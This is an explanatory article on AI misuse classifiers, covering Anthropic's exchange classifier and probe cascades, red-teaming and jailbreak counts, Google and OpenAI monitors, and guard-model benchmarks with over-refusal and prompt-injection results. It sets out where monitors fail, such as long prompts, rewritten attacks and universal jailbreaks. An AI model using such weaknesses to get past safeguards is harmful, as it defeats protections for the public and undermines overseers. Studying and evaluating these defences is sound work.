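The exchange classifier first checks the request, as an input classifier does. As the core model writes its answer, the system passes the new tokens to the classifier in batches, and the classifier evaluates each batch in the context of the whole conversation. With caching, the classifier does not have to reprocess the earlier text for each batch.

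Cunningham and colleagues then had red-teamers attack both designs to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers that scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. Both designs had a 0.1% limit on WildChat refusals.

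| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Core model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The number of vulnerabilities found per query fell by a factor of about 2.1 with the exchange classifier, which Anthropic summarises as cutting successful jailbreak attempts by more than half. Four attacks worked on all eight questions against the older system, and they took an average of 27 hours to find by the red-teamers' estimates. One attack worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

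The counts are too small to tell how large the improvement is. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities were spread at random across the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time.

The systems also guarded different core models. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The size of the classifier may matter more. The exchange classifier was built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the older output classifier was a smaller model, and larger classifiers generally catch more jailbreaks. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger classifier rather than from its access to the request. A test with two classifiers of the same size, one with the request and one without, would separate the two effects.

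The exchange system also needed about 50% more compute for its safeguards than the separate classifiers did, because its larger classifier has to process every answer as well as every request.

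## How can every message be checked at low cost?

Anthropic's exchange classifier ran a fairly large model on every request and answer, although nearly all were harmless. A cascade avoids most of this computation by running a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange, and one that needs more only on exchanges that look suspicious.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let *c*_1 be the cost of running the first-stage classifier on an average exchange, *c*_2 the cost of running the second-stage classifier, and *p* the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates to the second. The average cost per exchange is then

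*C* = *c*_1 + *p* · *c*_2

Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade from a second-stage classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a first-stage model about a third of its size and cost. The first stage escalated roughly 10% of traffic, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost.

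Escalating half as many exchanges (*p* = 5%) would lower the cost only from 0.43 to 0.38 times *c*_2. The team's final system saves much more by using an activation probe as a first stage that adds almost no cost. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 times *c*_2, roughly an eighth of the original cost.

The team's measured costs agree with this. If Anthropic's older pair of input and output classifiers costs 100, the first cascade costs 27.8 and the final system 3.5, also an eightfold drop. Another of the team's figures fits the formula less well. The exchange classifier costs 150 on this scale, and the team credits the updated second-stage model alone with a threefold saving, which would make *c*_2 50 and the first cascade about 22. Either the real saving was a little smaller or both cascades have some overhead that the formula leaves out.

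The first stage of a cascade can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check, which uses extra compute, and not directly to a refusal. Checking 10% of traffic twice makes a product only a little more expensive to run, while refusing 10% would make it unusable. The team could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

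Attacks that the first stage misses are a bigger problem, because the second stage never receives them. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second stage flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93% of all attacks (0.98 × 0.95). Even a perfect second stage could not raise the total above 98%.

### How a linear probe works

As the core model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of activations. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

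*z*_t = *W* · *ψ*_t + *b*

*p*_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*_t))

Here *ψ*_t is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. The score *z*_t, called a logit, can be any number. The second line converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful, so a logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 3 gives about 95%.

For a core model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

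Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe worked best when it used every layer, letting through about 1.4% of recorded attacks. More got through when it used only every second or every fourth layer.

#### Averaging the scores

A single token can get a high score by accident, and one flag is enough to stop an answer. During training, the team therefore averaged the logits over the last *M* tokens:

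*z̄*_t = (*z*_t + *z*_(t−1) + … + *z*_(t−M+1)) / *M*

The probe worked best with *M* at around 16. Suppose the system flags an answer when the average score over 16 tokens is above 0. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, so the system does not flag the answer. If sixteen tokens in a row score 1 each, the average is 1, and the system flags it. Much longer windows made the probe worse, probably because they dilute short harmful passages.

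Once deployed, the system replaces the window with a running average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so it stores only one number per conversation instead of the last sixteen scores.

#### Weighting the loss

The loss that spares harmless openings weights the penalty at each token by the probe's own score there:

*L* = Σ *w*_t · BCE(*y*, *p̄*_t)

*w*_t = exp(*z̄*_t / *τ*) / Σ_k exp(*z̄*_k / *τ*)

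BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, *y* is the label, and *p̄*_t is the probability corresponding to the averaged logit. The weights add up to 1, and the temperature *τ*, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

Take an answer with just two scored positions, −4 in the opening and 3 later on. The weights are about 0.001 and 0.999. The penalties depend on whether the label is harmful or harmless:

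| Label | Penalty in the opening | Penalty later on | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.02 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 3.05 | 1.53 | 3.05 |

In the harmful answer, the weighting removes nearly all of the penalty for the low score on the harmless opening. The later score in the harmless answer is a false alarm and keeps its full penalty.

The probe can't reduce its loss by giving low scores to every position in a harmful answer. If both positions scored −4, each would have a weight of 0.5 and the loss would be 4.02. The probe has to give a high score somewhere, and this works best where the text is most clearly harmful.

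Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further. The team then compared the probe with its two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used for training. All three were held to the same 0.1% limit on WildChat refusals. The probe outperformed the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more scientific requests that were harmless, but this matters less in a first stage than it would if every flag led to a refusal.

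### Why a second check has to make different mistakes

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system acts if either one flags. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same attacks, the system still misses 10%, and the second classifier adds nothing. In general, when each classifier misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

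*m*² + *r* · *m* · (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, the system misses 5.5% of attacks. A moderate correlation therefore removes half the benefit that independent classifiers would bring.

A system that acts when either classifier flags a message collects the false alarms of both. Requiring both flags leaves only the false alarms they share, but lets through any attack that either one misses. Adding the scores is a compromise, because strong evidence from one classifier can outweigh mild evidence from the other.

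Cunningham and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation to measure how much their classifiers overlapped. It compares how two classifiers rank the same attack attempts from least to most suspicious, and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers, although the team had trained all of them on the same kind of data. One likely reason is that both text classifiers use the words, while the probe uses the core model's internal state.

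Averaging the outputs of the Haiku-based classifier and the probe let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the Haiku-based classifier with the smaller text classifier, which costs more to run than the probe, helped only modestly.

The team chose the weight for each pair using the same attacks it used to report the results, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. The effect is probably small for the pairing of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well. A rank correlation is also only an indirect measure of how many attacks both classifiers would miss at their actual thresholds, because it covers the whole range of scores.

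### The production system

The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe throughout generation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

Suppose the final threshold is 0 and the probe's logit is 2. If the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the system flags the exchange. If the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the answer continues. The classifier can therefore clear an exchange that the probe scored as suspicious, but only if its own score is well below 0.

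Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Of every million requests, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the full system flagged about 500, so the second stage cleared roughly 99% of what it received. Some of the 500 may have been harmful, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of requests.

The paper compares four systems and reports their costs relative to the older pair of input and output classifiers. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that works on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

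| System | Core model | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
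| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The cascade with the probe is by far the cheapest. However, it refuses more requests, flagging about 140 more per million than the cascade of text classifiers.

Anthropic calculated its figure of roughly 1% extra compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be larger for a smaller core model, because a Haiku-based second stage uses about the same compute per token whichever model it protects.

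### How reliable is the robustness ranking?

The last system's low vulnerability rate is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 queries. For the oldest system, with 13 vulnerabilities, the interval is 1.0 to 3.2. The two intervals mostly overlap.

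A direct comparison gives a similar result. If the oldest and newest systems were equally robust and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random across the queries, the newest would have at most one about 15% of the time. The newest system is even harder to distinguish from the cascade of text classifiers. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at most one almost half the time.

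The data better support the broader claim that the three newer systems, which all judge the answer together with the request, are as a group more robust than the oldest. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries between them, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer systems between 4% and 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence, though grouping the systems after seeing the results weakens it a little.

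Anthropic also changed the red-teaming programme. For both cascades, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the red-teamers. But Anthropic also paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, which may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that worked on six or seven. Those attacks still count as high-risk vulnerabilities, so it is unclear which systems the changes favoured.

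The time it took to find a vulnerability is also inconclusive. The one vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find, which the team points out is the longest minimum time of the four systems. But a minimum tends to fall as the number of findings grows, and this system had only one. The five vulnerabilities in the cascade of text classifiers took an average of 33 hours to find.

No attack on the newest system worked on all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Within the reward programme, no attack on the cascade of text classifiers worked on all eight either. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

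### Two refusal rates for the older design

Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which added 0.38%. But the older design's rate in the table above is only 0.073%, which would make the drop about 32%.

The two figures come from different versions of the design. The 0.38% comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose classifiers covered only chemical weapons and could refuse up to 5% of single-turn WildChat requests.

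Cunningham and colleagues built their own version, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but had the stricter 0.1% limit. They measured its refusals in the first week after deployment. A wider policy would normally produce more refusals, so the limit is the most likely reason for the lower figure, though neither paper tests this.

The 0.073% figure is the better baseline for the new design because the same team measured both systems on live traffic. Compared with that baseline, the new design improves mainly on cost.

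### Long prompts are hard for simple probes

Anthropic tested its probe on exchanges cut to at most 20,000 tokens, but some products accept prompts of a million. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes at that length in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these check only the request.

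The simplest design averages the probe's scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains 900 harmful tokens, and each scores 10 points higher than the rest. They raise the average by only 0.01, so the probe almost never detects them. Another design keeps a running average and takes its highest value. This catches short harmful passages, but a million-token prompt offers many chances for a false alarm.

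The team's preferred probe, which is more elaborate, first transforms the activations with a small neural network. It then scores overlapping windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as informative. The highest window score becomes the score for the prompt. The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
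|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Preferred probe, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The second linear probe uses a running average, as Anthropic's does, but the Google team trained it without the weighted loss. Its 13.55% false positive rate suggests that long prompts may be a problem for such probes, but the rate for Anthropic's system could be different.

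The team trained its preferred probe only on short prompts. Another type of probe, trained directly on long prompts, had a slightly lower error of 2.38% but was 22 times as expensive to train, because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory.

The preferred probe is further behind Flash at catching attacks than the weighted error in the last column suggests. The team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because ordinary traffic is much more common. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. On attacks that another model had automatically rewritten, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

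Anthropic claims in its summary that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. The Google tests don't refute this, since they involve a different subject and a different kind of probe, but they give no sign that probes have a general advantage over classifiers that work from the text.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to Flash. Anthropic's system instead sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage, including those with the highest scores. Google's arrangement avoids running Flash on clear attacks, but Flash can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold.

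The Google cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, and the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google drew on this work for the misuse probes it has put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Filtering by topic or by risk

The first stage of OpenAI's two-tier monitor for biology is different because it only has to recognise a subject, not an attack. The GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes this stage as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the content that does.

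Recognising a subject is generally easier than recognising harmful intent, so a topical filter can be simple and still miss little, but it also escalates harmless messages about biology. For a general chatbot, *p* is roughly the share of traffic about biology, which may be small. For a company that sells a tutoring service to biology students, *p* could be close to 1, and the cascade would save almost nothing. The students wouldn't necessarily see more refusals, because refusals still depend on the second tier.

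Cybersecurity is harder to filter this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests in this field closely resemble defensive security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. A filter broad enough to catch them would probably also escalate a lot of everyday coding. This may be one reason to use a first stage that screens for risk instead of topic.

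Alibaba tested a cascade of that kind in *PGuard*. An activation-based guard checks everything and sends flagged content to YuFeng-XGuard, a separate reasoning guard model. The first guard flagged 0.215% of answers to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. YuFeng-XGuard cleared about three-quarters of those, leaving 16 answers (0.056%) flagged. The cascade made about 99.8% fewer calls to YuFeng-XGuard than sending it every answer would have.

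Alibaba also ran both guards on a set of jailbreak prompts and the answers they produced:

| System | Harmful cases caught | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard alone | 95.16% | 95.16% | 95.16 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 95.16% | 90.77% | 92.91 |
| Cascade of both | 95.16% | 98.33% | 96.72 |

All of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Alibaba correctly explains that the first tier limits how many harmful cases any cascade can catch, but there seems to be another limit too. The cascade needs a flag from both guards, and in the table it caught exactly as many harmful cases as each guard did alone. If YuFeng-XGuard judged the cases the same way in both tests, the two guards must have caught the same cases, so running both on every message would have caught nothing more.

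The two guards' false alarms overlapped much less than their misses, so the second tier could remove most of PGuard's false alarms. The guards may miss the same cases partly because Alibaba adapted PGuard's risk categories from YuFeng-XGuard's. But the test looks small. The percentages are consistent with 62 harmful cases and three misses for each guard. If so, the cascade's only advantage over PGuard was two fewer false alarms.

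Some providers still run a compute-intensive check on everything in a category. Whenever the deployed GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.6, is used with tools, OpenAI monitors it for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers or users intended. OpenAI acknowledges that this has a "significant compute cost".

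## How often do the classifiers err?

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 106 is correct.

In general, if a share *π* of requests is harmful, the share of flags that are right is

*P* = *π* · *D* / (*π* · *D* + (1 − *π*) · *F*)

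where *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate. With *D* at 95%, the formula gives these values of *P*:

| Harmful requests | *F* = 1% | *F* = 0.1% | *F* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 16% |

When harm is rare, the false positive rate affects *P* much more than the detection rate. In the opening example, even if the classifier caught every harmful request, only 1 flag in 101 would be right. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05%, about the rate at which Anthropic's cascade with a probe flagged live requests, would make about 1 flag in 6 right. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would then get a false alarm about every 100 days instead of every five.

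### An independent comparison

*BELLS-O* compares 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of its authors sells guard models. Some of the systems are specialised guard models, and the others are general-purpose models, the newest from March 2026, that the team prompted to act as classifiers. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's constitutional classifiers because other developers can't use them separately from Anthropic's models.

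The main test is content moderation, which here means recognising plainly worded harmful content. The team left out borderline cases and assembled 300 harmless requests and 1,100 harmful ones, with 100 in each of 11 categories such as privacy, self-harm and cyberattacks. A second set pairs most of the requests with answers.

The team wrote some of the harmful requests, took others from existing datasets and generated the rest with an uncensored Mistral model. In an early run, a small Mistral classifier scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system, probably because the generated requests had traces of a related model's style. After the team had an unrelated model rewrite those requests, the Mistral classifier's score dropped to 94% and the other scores barely moved.

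The table shows ten of the 24 systems. The times are for checking a request.

| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 |
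| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Specialised | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
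| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

Several systems flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but with so small a sample, that result is still consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. By the same statistical method, the team would have needed about 7,700 harmless requests with no flags to show that a rate is below 0.05%.

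Some low detection rates may reflect a difference in policy. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those about manipulation, which includes scams and misinformation. Its own categories may not cover much of that material.

Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 65% of the harmful requests and 92% of the harmful answers. An answer gives a classifier more information, but these answers were unusually blatant because the team told the model that wrote them to be as harmful as possible.

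### Are specialised classifiers better than general models?

The best specialised and general models caught about the same share of harmful content. On requests, Qwen3Guard had the highest detection rate, but its leads over gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B were not statistically significant. On answers, no difference among the top five systems was significant.

Qwen3Guard may still be slightly better than gpt-oss-120b, but probably by no more than three percentage points. The two disagreed on 63 of the harmful requests, and Qwen3Guard was right on 40 of them. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. *BELLS-O* made ten such comparisons, so it required a probability below 0.5% to call a difference statistically significant.

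The practical advantage of specialised models is speed. The median specialised system was about five times as fast as the median general one. Part of this gap arose because the team ran many of the specialised models on its own machine, with no network delay. Among systems it reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast. As an input classifier, GPT-5.2 would delay every answer by about a second.

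Cost depends more on how a developer runs the model. Checking 1,000 requests one at a time cost $0.129 with Qwen3Guard and $0.064 with gpt-oss-120b. Processing requests in large batches on a cheaper chip cut Qwen3Guard's cost to $0.004. A busy product can batch its requests this way, but a small one may pay for a chip that sits idle.

The settings can matter more than the choice between the leading models. The results above count Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as harmful. If the developer lets controversial requests through, detection drops from 94.9% to 82.3%. The general models all received the same one-line instruction, which suited some better than others. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on requests from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%.

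General models had a clearer advantage at detecting jailbreaks. The test included harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, and the team labelled these prompts harmless. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them and the median general model 14.2%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, so it seems to have reacted mainly to the template. Some developers would accept this because they want to stop any jailbreak attempt, whatever the request.

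Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while their detection rates were within about a percentage point of each other.

Specialised detectors did better than general models on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text a model reads. One detector, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of these attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison probably understates the general models' ability, because the team asked them whether a text was harmful, and many injected instructions are fairly harmless in themselves.

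### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Over-refusal means refusing requests that a system should answer. XSTest, a common test for it, consists of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a new guard model and reports that it wrongly flags 4.80% of these prompts. Chen lists rates of 7.2% to 12.4% for Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma.

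Classifiers raise false alarms on ordinary instructions as well as trick questions. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard, included only as a point of comparison, flagged 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench and 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.37%). Two other detectors together flagged only four of the same 1,805 prompts, but they stopped fewer attacks.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts refusals by both the classifier and the core model, because users don't care which one refused them. On 100 harmless prompts, a model without added safeguards refused 8. With a guard model in front of it, 26 prompts went unanswered. An added instruction that encouraged the model to refuse raised the number to 39, although the instruction blocked nothing itself. With only 100 prompts, the true rate for the guarded system could be from about 18% to 35%, but the increase from 8 is too large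 to be due to chance.

Checking only the request makes over-refusal worse, as Li and Zhan argue in *Safe Responses Matter* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text. A model may respond to a harmful request with a harmless refusal or warning, and a classifier that blocks the request prevents those responses too. Someone who asks how to hurt themselves, for example, might get a standard refusal instead of the support the core model would have offered. Li and Zhan therefore propose predicting from the model's activations whether its answer will be harmful. The argument is weaker for the most dangerous subjects, where a provider may not want to rely on the core model to respond safely.

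Alibaba's figures for *PGuard* show a similar difference between requests and answers. On collections of ordinary harmless text, its versions flagged on average between 3.69% and 5.05% of requests and between 2.32% and 2.80% of answers. Both versions of Qwen3Guard in the comparison flagged more requests than PGuard.

### The same guard on different tests

*CorrectGuard*, by Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), used 13 public datasets to test two of the guard models that also appear in *BELLS-O*. Most of the datasets contain prompt injections or attempts to extract information. The table compares the results with those for the clear-cut requests in *BELLS-O*.

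| Guard model | Test | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Clear-cut requests | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 13 mixed datasets | 46% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Clear-cut requests | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 13 mixed datasets | 49% | 6% |

Most of the misses probably occur because the guards weren't built to detect hidden instructions. Qwen3Guard mainly classifies harmful content, and an instruction hidden in an email may contain nothing harmful. But the higher figure is more relevant for a developer whose assistant reads email.

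Results for ShieldGemma are harder to reconcile. In *TRACE*, ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. But in *BELLS-O*, the 2-billion-parameter version flagged no harmless requests and missed 82% of the harmful ones. A classifier that misses most blatant requests shouldn't also flag a lot of safe text, so the two teams probably ran the model with different instructions or thresholds.

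BELLS-O also gives a rare outside measurement of a provider's built-in classifiers. When the team sent prompts to Claude, Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes stopped the exchange before the model gave a verdict, and the team counted each stop as a flag. Without the stops, Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate on harmless prompts in jailbreak templates falls from 14.4% to 3.5%, which implies that Anthropic's classifiers stopped roughly 11% of those prompts.

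Anthropic's own figure of 0.05% is far lower than 11%, but it comes from ordinary traffic to a different model, whereas these prompts were designed to look like attacks. The 11% is also approximate, because the team had to infer the stops from empty replies and many of the harmless prompts were variations on a single sentence.

### Other languages and long inputs

The content-moderation tests in *BELLS-O* are almost entirely in English, but its jailbreak tests include requests translated into less widely used languages. Among the nine general models tested on both, the median detection rate was 89.5% in English and 73.9% on the translated requests. Only some of the English requests were translated, but those were about as hard for these models as the rest. GPT-5.2, however, did almost equally well on both.

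False alarm rates can also vary widely between models that lack training on a subject. Before such training, the small encoder wrongly flagged just over a third of Chen's harmless Chinese legal questions, while another model, which encodes the question and the possible verdicts separately, flagged 90%.

There is less evidence on long inputs, because the BELLS-O content tests consist mostly of short, direct requests. The Google DeepMind tests with million-token prompts are more informative, but they cover only cyberattacks and one model's probes. Longer inputs also take longer to screen. PIGuard needed about 0.03 seconds per prompt in most of the BELLS-O jailbreak and injection datasets, but 1.1 seconds in the one with the longest prompts.

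### Can developers trust the scores?

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort *N* verdicts into groups by confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group *m*, weighted by the group's size *n*_m:

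ECE = Σ (*n*_m / *N*) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.075.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an error of 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard and 0.0875 for their own LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption predicts the hidden words better. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the model consider the whole text and rely less on a few alarming words. In one of their examples, moving the phrase "credit card details"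 within a prompt changed the verdict of some ordinary guard models.

Training on a narrow subject can reduce the error further. Chen reports an error of 0.0112 for the trained encoder on the legal and compliance test, compared with 0.1311 for an older classifier based on word frequencies. This result and LLaDA-Guard's both come from the developers' own tests.

Even a well-calibrated score can be badly wrong on live traffic, because it depends on how common harm was in the test. Lek and colleagues calculate their probabilities on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a text is harmful. If only 1 live request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds become

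19 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 0.0019

or about 1 in 530. The calculation assumes that the harmful and harmless texts in the test otherwise resemble live ones. A developer who reads the score as "95% likely to be harmful" would be wrong almost every time. It is safer to set the threshold by measuring how many harmless live requests it would flag.

### Why are errors on live traffic hard to measure?

To measure a false positive rate, someone must decide which flagged requests were harmless. Faulkner and colleagues explain that privacy rules often prevent this. Some business customers' contracts bar the provider from keeping their data or letting employees read it, so the provider can count the flags but can't check whether they were right. Missed attacks are even harder to find because they are somewhere in the huge volume of unflagged traffic.

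Faulkner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other datasets, then asked it to estimate whether each of a guard's decisions on an unseen dataset was correct. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the best version was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69% for always assuming that the guard was correct.

This could help a provider find types of request that a guard handles badly, but an estimator that is wrong about 17% of the time can't measure a false positive rate of 0.05%, because its own mistakes would outnumber the guard's by hundreds to one. The estimator was also unreliable across subjects. For Qwen3Guard, the same method did better on only 6 of the 13 datasets than assuming the guard was right.

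Error rates can also change when the developer changes nothing. *BELLS-O* compared its results with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's false positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because the company had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate on requests dropped by 4.3 points, although both runs used the same dated version of the model, and the paper could not explain the drop.

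### A low overall rate can hide a high rate in one field

A provider's flag rate on all traffic is an average over every subject people ask about. If subject *k* makes up a share *a*_k of requests and the classifier flags a share *f*_k of them, the overall rate is

*f* = Σ *a*_k · *f*_k

Suppose 1% of requests are about biology and a classifier for biological weapons flags only biology requests. If it flags 0.05% of all requests, it flags 5% of the biology requests. If biology makes up only 0.1% of requests, the same overall rate means that it flags half of them.

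Anthropic's first classifiers had different error rates for ordinary traffic and conversations about chemistry. The rate for a whole field can also be misleading, because a student asking how cells divide is less likely to trigger a flag than a researcher asking about a dangerous virus.

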